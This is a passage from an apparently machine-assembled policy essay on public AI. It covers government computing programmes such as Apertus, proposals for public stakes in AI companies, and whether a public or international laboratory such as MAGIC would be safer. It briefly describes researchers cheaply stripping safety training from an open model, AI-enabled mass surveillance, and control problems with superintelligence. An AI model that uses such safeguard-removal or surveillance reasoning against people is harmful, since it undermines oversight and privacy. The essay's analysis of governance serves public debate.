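- In networked collaboration, it pays universities and research institutes to build and run things, as New York and Canada do.
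- In state-corporate fusion, it works through companies that it owns or strongly influences, as China and the United Arab Emirates do.
- Public options include Japan's ABCI supercomputer, which sells time to companies as well as researchers, from about $1,400.

Outsourcing is the quickest option because the resources already exist. Sitaraman and Parek think it is also the worst for a government's independence, since officials learn little about the technology and find it harder to judge what contractors offer them. Public options build more expertise but need steady funding for years. The British government cancelled $1.7 billion of computing projects after the 2024 election, then said a few months later that it wanted to expand the country's computing power.

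The study describes what governments had set up by May 2025 but does not measure how much people used it or how good it was, so it cannot show which approach works best. Every programme depends on private suppliers somewhere, and the study is more useful for tracing where. Denmark's public AI centre relies on the foundation behind the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Even Alps, which a public university runs, is a machine from the American company HPE that uses Nvidia chips.

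A government can reduce this dependence by choosing its suppliers carefully. The designers of Dawn, a British supercomputer, bought Intel chips instead of Nvidia's because software written for Nvidia's system is hard to move to other chips. That choice may slow progress, since most AI researchers are used to Nvidia's tools. Public programmes can also supply each other. Singapore built several versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on models from Meta and Google, but has since based one on Apertus, partly because its researchers wanted to know exactly what data the underlying model was trained on.

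### What the spending gap proves

Public budgets for AI are tiny compared with private ones. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a total of about $650 billion that year on data centres and other capital equipment, or $1.8 billion a day. The table shows how long the four companies would take, at that rate, to spend the entire budget of some public programmes.

| Programme | Total budget | Time for the four companies to spend as much |
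|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, New York | $490 million | 7 hours |
| IndiaAI Mission, five years | $1.2 billion | 16 hours |
| Canada's public computing plan | C$2 billion | 20 hours |
| US research resource, six years, as proposed | $2.6 billion | 35 hours |
| EU gigafactory fund | €20 billion | 13 days |

This is strong evidence that no government on the list will match the companies at the frontier under its present plans. The companies can train larger models, try many more ideas and fund more failed attempts. A government also could not give everyone free use of a leading model for this money. At the $12 per user assumed in the previous section's example, serving 100 million Europeans would cost $1.2 billion a year.

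Public AI may still be worthwhile despite the spending gap, because the two sums pay for different things. Most of the companies' new equipment will serve paying customers, and some of their spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI. Each of these companies spends thousands of times more in a year than it costs to train a model like Apertus. A public body that wants a good translator for Romansh does not need to outspend Google.

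Falling training costs help a government that is content to trail the best models, but how much they help depends on the rate. If the best model today costs $1 billion to train and costs fall tenfold each year, as Anson Ho guesses, matching it in two years would cost $10 million. If costs fall only threefold each year, it would cost $111 million, and a government with $15 million to spend would be almost four years behind. Uncertainty about this rate matters more to public AI than most differences between national budgets.

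A public model that stays two years behind the frontier will keep improving as the frontier does. It will eventually be good enough for work whose difficulty does not change much, such as translating a tax form. Liip's results suggest that Apertus 1.5 is already good enough for many questions to a city council. On the 20 test questions, it tied with Luna on 12 and won 2.

Public models will take longer to become capable of other work. Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Artificialy, likes Apertus for translation but finds it worse than other open-weight models at tasks with several steps, such as comparing and booking flights. Companies are now selling AI agents for these tasks. In competitive fields, a model that is good enough by the standards of two years ago may be worth very little, because competitors will be using better ones.

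A model that is cheap to train can still be expensive to use. The price Liip paid for Apertus depended on the cost of running the model, and private companies have become very good at reducing that cost. The Apertus team has released 16 compact models, which should be cheaper to run, but Liip still wanted something between the 8-billion-parameter model and the 70-billion one.

### Can governments hire and buy well enough?

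Glenn Lockwood thinks public pay is only part of the problem. He says good engineers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports the best performers. A government that trains its own experts will lose many of them once they see what companies offer.

Advocates of public AI often blame contractors for the delays and high prices of government projects, and hope that public competition would discipline them. Lockwood replies that supercomputers arrive late because each is the first of its kind, and a public team would face the same risk. He also thinks AI companies already have more demand than they can meet, so a company may sell its capacity elsewhere if a government expects low prices and imposes more paperwork than other customers do.

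He observes that many of the benefits people want from public AI come from applications, for instance in welfare or medicine, while most of the money would go to data centres and general models that private companies have already built. He would rather governments work with those companies than copy them.

The strongest reply is Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters that university researchers, doctoral students and public engineers trained on a public machine, at a cost that was modest by the industry's standards. Early runs were slow and unstable because the file storage could not keep up, a fault in Nvidia's driver interrupted some processors, and a bug in the operating system crashed machines. The engineers fixed or worked around these problems. Universities can attract people whom a ministry could not, since they offer interesting research and the freedom to publish it.

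Staff turnover also does less harm to a university than to a ministry. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes training specialists as one of the purposes of Apertus, because few students elsewhere get to work on a modern model. If a graduate leaves the project for a Swiss company, the Swiss economy keeps the skills the country paid to teach her, but it loses them if she joins OpenAI in San Francisco.

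But Apertus also supports Lockwood in some ways. The engineers fixed several of the faults with their suppliers, which is the kind of partnership he recommends. The scores also fit his view about talent. The Swiss team used about as much computation as Meta but produced a weaker model. The team's data rules explain part of the difference, and Meta's larger and better-paid staff may well explain some of the rest.

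Even so, his objections are weak when a government funds a university team to build something useful without competing at the frontier. His advice to buy from companies also depends on officials who can tell a good offer from a bad one. India's reported problem with old chips shows what can happen when a buyer chooses mainly by price. A government probably needs some people who have trained models themselves, even if it buys most of its AI.

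### What would count as success?

No public programme has matched the best private models, and most were not trying to. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, said the model "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". This will disappoint anyone who wants public AI to give citizens the same capabilities as large corporations. Nothing in the record suggests that a democratic government could match the best private models without spending far more than any has yet proposed.

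Serving neglected languages and tasks is a more realistic goal, and the results are better. About 40 percent of Apertus's original training text is in languages other than English. Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has about 60,000 speakers, so companies have little reason to work on it. *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), an article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com, reported in October that Apertus had become clearly better at translating into Romansh, with help from the Romansh language organisation's translation system. Artificialy often prefers Apertus to other models for work in the four national languages.

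Apertus learned from more than 1,800 languages, but the later training that teaches it to follow instructions covered only 149, so the often repeated larger figure overstates its language ability. Local developers also don't always produce the models with the best local knowledge. On the Apertus team's test of facts about Switzerland, the larger Apertus model scored 60.2 percent and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, made in China, scored 72.7 percent, both before chat training. Apertus reached 67.2 percent after its chat training.

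Qwen's score raises the question of why governments should pay to train their own models. Ticino's migration office needs to keep personal documents on servers it trusts, but it could do that with any open-weight model, including a stronger one from Meta or Alibaba. A government may have reasonable grounds for rejecting those models, though they are narrower than the promise of AI for everyone. It may want to know what data the model learned from, or need a language that companies' models handle badly. It may also want a public model, even a weaker one, as a fallback in case companies stop publishing theirs.

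There is no sign yet that public models hold down private prices. A public model can put pressure on a company's prices only if customers might switch to it, and they are unlikely to switch to one that costs four times as much and gives slightly worse answers. OpenAI may be selling Luna cheaply to win customers, and if it raised the price fivefold, Apertus would be cheaper. That would put some limit on what OpenAI could charge a city like Zurich, although other companies' open-weight models already do the same. For now, Liip has to restrict how much text it gives Apertus to afford using it.

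## Should the public own the AI companies?

A government whose own models are years behind could instead take a share of the companies that make the best ones. It would then own part of a working business, with trained models, chips and engineers, and would not have to build one. The size of the share and the rights attached to it determine what the public could do with it.

| Arrangement | Example | What the public can decide |
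|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | The US government's 10 percent of Intel | Very little, because other shareholders can outvote it |
| Fund that pays dividends | Alaska's oil fund | How to spend the income |
| Half the shares or more | Sanders's bill | With half, it can block decisions; with more, it can choose the directors |
| Full nationalisation | Britain's railways from 1948 to the 1990s | Everything, including whether to close the business, but it bears all the losses |

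A dividend fund can hold a stake of any size because its purpose is to distribute money rather than run the company. For control, special rights can matter more than the size of the stake. The German state of Lower Saxony has only a fifth of the votes at Volkswagen, but a law written for the company lets it block major decisions.

### How Sanders's fund would work

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate), would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. These include developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, chip makers, data-centre owners and robotics firms. That breadth explains why the fund is estimated at $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone would cost a little over $1 trillion, according to the essay *Wind of change*.

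Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the Treasury half of the total. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, pointed out that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, because 50 would give the public only a third. Nobody would have to hand over existing shares, but every owner's percentage would halve, including that of the pension funds that invest many Americans' savings.

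The tax would also apply to shares issued later, even those given to staff. Suppose a company already half owned by the fund sells investors $10 billion of new shares. It must give the fund the same number for free. The investors will insist on getting what they paid for, so the fund's extra $10 billion comes out of the value of the existing shares, and the private owners bear half of that loss, or $5 billion. AI developers depend heavily on investors' money, so this clause could slow them down or push them to borrow instead.

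Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work, and the two resulting companies could not share directors or have joint ventures. Google would have to separate its AI from its search engine, which now uses AI to answer many queries. Sanders conceded in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that owning part of such a company is "complicated".

A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and name the public's directors. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. At most four members could belong to one party, but when one party controls both chambers, its leaders would write every list. The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of other commissions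 who had similar protection.

The public's directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. But with exactly half the votes, the commission could block proposals but would need the support of at least one private shareholder to pass its own. Shareholders don't usually vote on training runs, so to stop one, the public's directors would have to persuade the rest of the board, and the board would then have to enforce its decision. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

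The bill also forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This partly answers the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, which warned that companies with a common owner would act together. But the rule also makes the fund a poor way to slow AI development. If the commission voted for the same 90-day waiting period at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, any of them could object that this was illegal coordination. A fund meant to let Americans slow AI down would need an exception to the rule for safety.

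Roll Call (2026) thought the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Like Sanders's other bills, it will lapse in January 2027.

### What would each person get?

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million Americans. The table applies the same rate to two smaller stakes. One is the 5 percent of OpenAI that the company reportedly offered the government in July 2026, worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026).

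| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person | If the companies lose 90% of their value | If they grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 | 63 cents | $63 |
| Half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $1 trillion | $147 | $15 | $1,471 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $1,029 | $103 | $10,294 |

If the companies fail completely, every payment is zero. The $10,294 payment is hardly realistic, because the companies would have to be worth a combined $140 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Tenfold growth is easier to imagine for the three developers alone.

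Even $1,029 may be an overestimate. The fund would own shares, and the bill bars any payment that would require selling them, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. Because private shareholders would receive dividends too, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. That is more than Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on data centres and other equipment in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill (Fortune, 2026).

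Asked about this, Sanders said that Americans could not lose money on the shares: "We're not buying it. We're getting it." The public would pay nothing for the shares, but if Congress had promised people health care counting on $350 billion a year, a crash would force it to find the money elsewhere or break the promise. The bill does forbid using the fund to rescue failing AI companies.

### Arguments for public ownership

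Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, code, art and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share the proceeds. The LPE Project, which publishes left-leaning work on law and economics, goes further, arguing that the models would be worthless without this data. But they would also be worthless without chips and engineers, so the argument supports giving the public a share but doesn't show that it should be half. Sanders's favourite precedents, the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, don't settle the matter either. The Washington Examiner objects that those governments already controlled the oil, whereas Sanders would take shares in private companies.

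The argument from collective knowledge also applies to people outside the United States. According to the bill's findings, AI's wealth "must benefit humanity", but the payments would go only to people in America. A Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model would get no money and no vote. Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, $350 billion would come to about $43 each.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue for public ownership on democratic grounds. A handful of companies are remaking work and public debate, they say, and shares would give the public a say in how the companies do it. They point out that many European and Asian governments hold stakes in large companies without abolishing capitalism. They are less happy with how Trump acquired government stakes, with little or no public debate.

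In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for the government to take over the companies completely. He likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control, and cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also objects to Anthropic's draft legislation, which he says would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

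Ackerman had already suggested a method in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* in November 2025. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president direct private production for national security. If AI companies ran out of money and asked for a bailout, the government could use the Act to impose very low contract prices, or it could put the companies into receivership. Ackerman admits that the Act may not allow outright nationalisation. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills, and the next year Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse.

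Ackerman's argument about danger is a good reason to take AI away from the companies but a weak one for handing it to the state. If a product might kill everyone, the obvious remedy is to stop making it. Public ownership would help only if the government used it to stop AI development, but his plan would put the armed forces in operational control of the data centres.

Nationalisation would be cheaper after a crash. Buying all of OpenAI at its March valuation would cost $852 billion. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recommend acting if investors give up on the two companies, so that the models could serve democratic values instead of profit. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) However, a company usually fails because its income does not cover its costs, and the public would take on those costs along with the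 models.

Socialists disagree about public ownership of AI companies. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) sees a strong case for taking more than half, and argues that executives who predict mass unemployment have little reason to call this unfair. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that companies designed AI to cheapen labour, and that a new owner would not change this. The second article has some support in the fact that $1,029 is only about a week's wages for someone who loses a job that paid $50,000 a year. The bill tells the commission to promote worker welfare, but protecting jobs from automation might leave less profit to share. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of AI even under public ownership.

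### Why Republicans are interested

Trump has done far more than Sanders to make the American government a shareholder. The government had announced about 30 such deals by the time the Council on Foreign Relations published *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. In the best-known deal, it became Intel's largest shareholder, using money that Congress had already set aside for chip-making grants. By July 2026 that stake was worth five times what it had cost, according to Wilkins and Tucker. This makes it easier to win support for the next deal, although one very good investment does not show that officials can choose companies well.

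In June Trump suggested that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public, making the public their partner. Altman had first pitched the idea to him in early 2025. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described Altman's proposal that each leading company contribute a 5 percent stake. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by 6 July, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

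A gift avoids the main legal objection to Sanders's bill. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and *Wind of change* concludes that the bill is probably unconstitutional. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and courts usually give Congress more freedom to tax than to seize property. But a tax that takes half a company's shares would end up before the Supreme Court.

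Companies seldom make gifts worth billions of dollars without expecting something in return. *Wind of change* compares Trump's approach to a protection racket, in which companies donate to stay in favour with an administration that punishes its critics. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own lack of profit. Both explanations could be right, and sharing wealth has little to do with either.

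### Would the state become too powerful?

Adam Thierer objects to public stakes in AI companies, whether large or small. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls full ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft". He argues that under either, officials would end up choosing which companies and technical ideas deserve support, and competition would suffer. He prefers broad taxes and general rules. His argument is convincing against a government that directs research, but less so against a fund that collects dividends and leaves decisions to others.

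David Sacks worries more about political control. He warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A government that owned AI could use it to rewrite history, watch Americans on a massive scale and reward approved behaviour. As safeguards, the bill requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter and include a privacy expert. These would probably not stop a determined president whose party controlled Congress. But a president can put pressure on AI companies even if the government owns no shares in them. In 2026, for example, export controls made Anthropic suspend two models.

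### Can a government restrain a company it owns?

A government that depends partly on AI profits has a reason not to restrain AI. Suppose Congress is considering a safety rule that would cut the value of the companies in Sanders's fund by 20 percent. The yearly payment per person would fall from $1,029 to $823, so a family of four would lose about $820 a year. Opponents of the rule would cite this loss, which would be much easier to explain to voters than the harm the rule might prevent.

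Volkswagen shows that a public owner can fail to prevent wrongdoing. The German state of Lower Saxony, a shareholder, had seats on its supervisory board while the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators, whose government owned no part of Volkswagen, exposed the fraud in 2015.

Advocates can reply that governments often restrict things that bring them money. Most governments tax tobacco heavily and still limit where people can smoke. Norway owns most of its largest oil company, yet nearly all the new cars sold there are electric. But Norway continues to look for oil, so the income may influence what its government is willing to stop.

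Taxing AI companies' profits instead of owning their shares would reduce the government's conflict of interest but not remove it, because the Treasury would still earn less whenever a rule cut those profits. Tax receipts fall more slowly than share prices, which also depend on profits that investors expect many years from now, so a new rule can wipe out a large part of a fund's value in a day.

The OpenAI offer looks worse than Sanders's plan in one respect. A 5 percent stake would give the government a $42.6 billion investment to protect but almost no power over what the company does. Owning half the shares, as Sanders proposes, would create a much larger conflict of interest, but it would also give the government a real chance to block dangerous decisions.

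Norway reduces the conflict between profiting from an industry and regulating it by investing its oil money in thousands of companies in other countries, so that its future income depends less on oil. An American fund could gradually sell its AI shares and invest the proceeds in the same way. People's payments would then be safer if the AI companies crashed, and Congress would lose less by regulating them. But each sale would also give up some of the shareholder votes that Sanders wants the public to have.

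## Would publicly built AI be safer?

A government that owns shares in AI companies has a reason to protect their profits, whereas a public laboratory would have no share price to worry about. Advocates also expect that a public laboratory would be easier to inspect, would answer to voters and would train experts who can check companies' claims. No public body has yet built a frontier model, so much of the evidence comes from older technologies.

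### Would a public laboratory take more care?

The Public AI Network expects public developers to work out high standards of safe design while companies "race to rapidly one-up each other". Governments could then make everyone follow those standards. A laboratory that sells nothing can certainly spend another year testing a model, but governments have deadlines and rivals too. In the 1950s Britain ran two reactors at Windscale to make material for nuclear weapons, and reduced their safety margins to test a hydrogen bomb sooner. One caught fire in October 1957 and scattered radioactive material over England and beyond, even though there was no commercial pressure to hurry. A public AI laboratory would avoid such pressure only if its government had not founded it to win a race.

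Openness makes a model easier to inspect. The Swiss team that made Apertus published its code, so anyone can check how the model was made. But nobody can tell from this what a model will do, since even its developers understand little of what happens inside it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine only one week of events. To be more open than that, a public laboratory would have to let outsiders see its internal records, even when the records embarrassed a minister. A law could require companies to do the same.

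Sitaraman and Pascal argue that if dangerous models appear, publicly accountable officials should be the first to encounter them. Lockwood replies that companies are accountable too, because their share prices usually fall when they harm society. A fall in share price would be little comfort after a catastrophe. But voters can hold officials to account only for what the public knows. After the Windscale fire, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full official report, and the public could not read it until 1988. A laboratory with military secrets would have a ready excuse to do the same, so it would need an independent inspector with the right to publish.

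The claim about experts has the best support. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models, although it has never built a frontier model. In the United States, a bill listed by Congress Docket as S. 2938 would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, partly in classified tests, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, about 0.04 percent of OpenAI's March valuation.

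Sitaraman and Pascal think public-sector AI safety researchers need frontier models of their own. Lockwood calls this "not tractable, full stop" and recommends working with the companies. The British institute's work supports his recommendation, provided that companies grant access or the law requires them to. Public experts also need practice in training models, but they can get it on models much smaller than frontier ones.

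### One more competitor

A careful public laboratory could still increase the total risk if less careful companies kept developing AI alongside it. Suppose each of two companies has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years, and a public laboratory has a 5 percent chance. The table is calculated as if these risks were independent.

| Who builds frontier AI | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
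|---|---|
| Two companies | 19% |
| Two companies and the public laboratory | 23% |
| One company and the public laboratory | 14.5% |
| The public laboratory alone | 5% |

On these figures, adding a public laboratory twice as careful as its rivals makes everyone less safe. Its example could offset the added risk by leading the companies to take more care, but only if each company's risk fell from 10 percent to about 7.7 percent or less. Otherwise, the public laboratory would reduce the danger only if it replaced companies.

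Publicly built AI could also make other countries hurry. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep saying there is a race. They expect a race to take time and money from safety research, increase secrecy and make cooperation on safety harder.

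The usual reply is that the leader can slow down when it needs to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that Washington would want to use the lead for safety. A lead gives a government time, but one that has justified huge spending by the need to stay ahead will find it hard to give up any of that lead.

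### What a state could do with it

Governments have police forces, armies and tax records, so they can do things with AI that companies cannot. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a country of 16 million. Suppose an AI system reads messages for 10 cents per million tokens, and each of 340 million Americans sends 50 messages a day of 100 tokens each. Reading them all would cost $170,000 a day, or about $62 million a year. At that price, the only barriers would be the law and the difficulty of obtaining the messages.

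A government could buy such a service from a company, so public ownership doesn't create the danger, but it does remove a company that might refuse. Sitaraman and Pascal treat a contractor's power to withhold its technology as a threat to national security, which it can be in a war. But the same power would protect the public if a president wanted to track political opponents. Public AI would need a substitute, such as judges who must approve each use and staff who can refuse an illegal order without losing their jobs.

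Military use adds another danger. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and tempt states to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Anyone trying to seize power today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A leader whose AI could do their work would need far fewer people. This is a strong argument against giving the only advanced system to one government, however democratic it is when the project begins.

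### When should a public model be open?

Publishing a model's weights lets more people use and study it, but the developer loses control over what they do with it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, ban users and withdraw the model, which it can't do once the weights are public. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

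How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Suppose ten of a model's users want to carry out a biological attack. The table shows the chance that at least one succeeds with the model's help, first if all ten can use it freely and then if a provider's safeguards stop nine of them.

| Chance that the model enables any one attacker to succeed | Open model | Provider stops nine of the ten |
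|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% |

Openness adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk in the first row and 55 points in the last. Many people would accept the smaller increase in return for wider access. The benefits of scrutiny are unlikely to grow as fast as the added risk, and a government can get many of those benefits by letting auditors examine unpublished weights.

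The risk of releasing an open model also depends on which models people can already get. Apertus gives attackers almost nothing new, because they can download stronger models from Meta or Alibaba. Sieker and colleagues want a "capstone" model that is fully open and near the frontier, which is much harder to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic withheld Mythos because it could carry out cyberattacks, and an open equivalent would have made that ability permanently available to anyone.

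As a compromise, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests waiting to publish a model's weights until the risks look low enough, perhaps after more capable models have surpassed it. Waiting helps against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the newer model to find and repair weaknesses first. It helps less against biological weapons, since instructions for making a virus still work after a more capable model comes out. A public laboratory would therefore have to test for each dangerous ability separately and keep some old models closed.

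A public project would also have to stop thieves from publishing its model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their models from well-resourced states without government help. Such help is an advantage of state involvement, although a government can guard a company's data centre without owning it.

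### The problem that ownership leaves alone

A public laboratory would face the same safety problem as OpenAI or Anthropic. It would train its models by much the same methods, and nobody knows how to make those methods produce a superintelligence that reliably does what people want. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should run a single AGI project, but warns that a careless one could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement.

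Ownership could change how a laboratory responds to signs of trouble. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board of technical experts the legal power to forbid training a new model. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause, and anyone who disagreed with a safety decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously. She suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system, for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

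She would also require safety reports at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set amount. In the company policies she compares, OpenAI's required new tests after each doubling, Anthropic's after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

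Her most important recommendation is that leaders stay willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly. A company can adopt this rule too, although following it could ruin the business. Stopping would be easier for a government in one way, because it would not go bankrupt, but it would have to admit to voters and rivals that an enormous national project had failed.

Governments can also pay for safety research without building frontier models. *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a bill to fund such work through a federal standards agency, because companies have little interest in paying for it. The office exaggerates in saying that "virtually no research" is under way on stopping AI from developing ambitions of its own, since the leading companies employ teams for this. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a larger version,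 an international safety project that would get access to companies' models by agreement. Such research would add knowledge without adding a competitor, as long as the results did not also make AI more capable.

### One laboratory for the whole world

If a public laboratory reduces risk only by replacing its rivals, the obvious next step is to ban the rivals. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid training runs above about 10²⁴ operations anywhere else, and cloud companies would have to block them.

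MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them to be easier to understand and limit. They would move on to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be specialised scientific tools, for instance to find a cure for cancer. MAGIC would check these tools and then share them among its members.

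Nobody knows what a proof of safety for a general model would look like, so MAGIC might never get past its first stage. The proposal would then amount to a ban that exempts a single well-funded project. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would be content with that, but governments that had joined for the economic benefits might not be.

The laboratory would also lack much of what makes public AI attractive. It would work offline, perhaps in a neutral place such as Singapore, and scientists who leaked its secrets could go to prison. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous systems, but voters would find it very hard to oversee a laboratory this secretive.

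Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the single centre they propose might have to keep even its safety research secret. If its researchers found a way to get today's abilities from smaller models, anyone who stole the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful. They also accept that one centre may be less inventive than many, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this.

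Other plans borrow the name of CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share machines that none could easily afford alone. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a think tank, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label "CERN for AI" for quite different things. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* is a European blueprint for a centre to develop trustworthy AI and help European industry. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage wants companies and countries to merge their efforts in one civilian project. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a shared facility for all frontier training, alongside an agency that would let countries accumulate large amounts of computing power only if they accepted checks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is modelled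 instead on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network.

| Plan | Who would govern it | What it would build | Must others stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states; no voting rule yet | Safer designs, then general AI | Yes, above 10²⁴ operations |
| CFG | European states and partners such as Canada | Trustworthy general AI, applications and chips | No |
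| Brundage | A growing group of companies and countries | AI far beyond human ability, after work on security and safety | No; it would rely on a large lead |
| Forethought | Mainly the United States, with eight other founders | AGI, then superintelligence | Yes, in member countries |

CFG's plan is the most realistic of these, and European politicians already like the idea. It would leave companies free to continue developing AI, so the table of risks above applies to it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that such a laboratory would remain two or three generations behind unless everyone else paused, which would make it fairly harmless but not much use for safety. CFG wants the centre to be able to advance the frontier one day, but if it succeeded, the centre would become another competitor. The centre would also accept industry funding, whereas the real CERN has only public funding.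 Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* gives this as one reason for CERN's success.

Brundage's version is closer to MAGIC. The partners would first make their chips and data centres secure enough to resist theft by the most capable states, then solve safety, and only then build far more capable AI. A large lead would give them time to do this. Some industry leaders sound receptive. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies were willing. He answered "I think so", as quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and said he had always hoped for scientific collaboration near this point. But a promise to pause if everyone else does requires no action until someone organises the others.

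If an accident at any one laboratory could cause a global catastrophe, having fewer laboratories means fewer chances of such an accident. Critics fear that a single laboratory would be a single point of failure, and it would indeed have no competing team to expose a bad decision. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) adds that a central body can be slow and brittle, and that strict rules make it harder to persuade countries to join.

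The fear of capture is better founded. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that an oppressive government could monopolise the technology, and finds no widespread agreement on how to govern such an organisation. Brundage wants a civilian project, but even he would have American intelligence officers test its defences, and he admits that the line between protection by security agencies and capture by them is fine.

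Forethought has the most detailed answer. Under its plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Forethought thinks this would make the plan acceptable to Washington and keep it from getting stuck in bureaucracy. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries, so any four founders could block them. The eight founders other than the United States would hold 15 percent of the votes, giving all nine a total of 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision.

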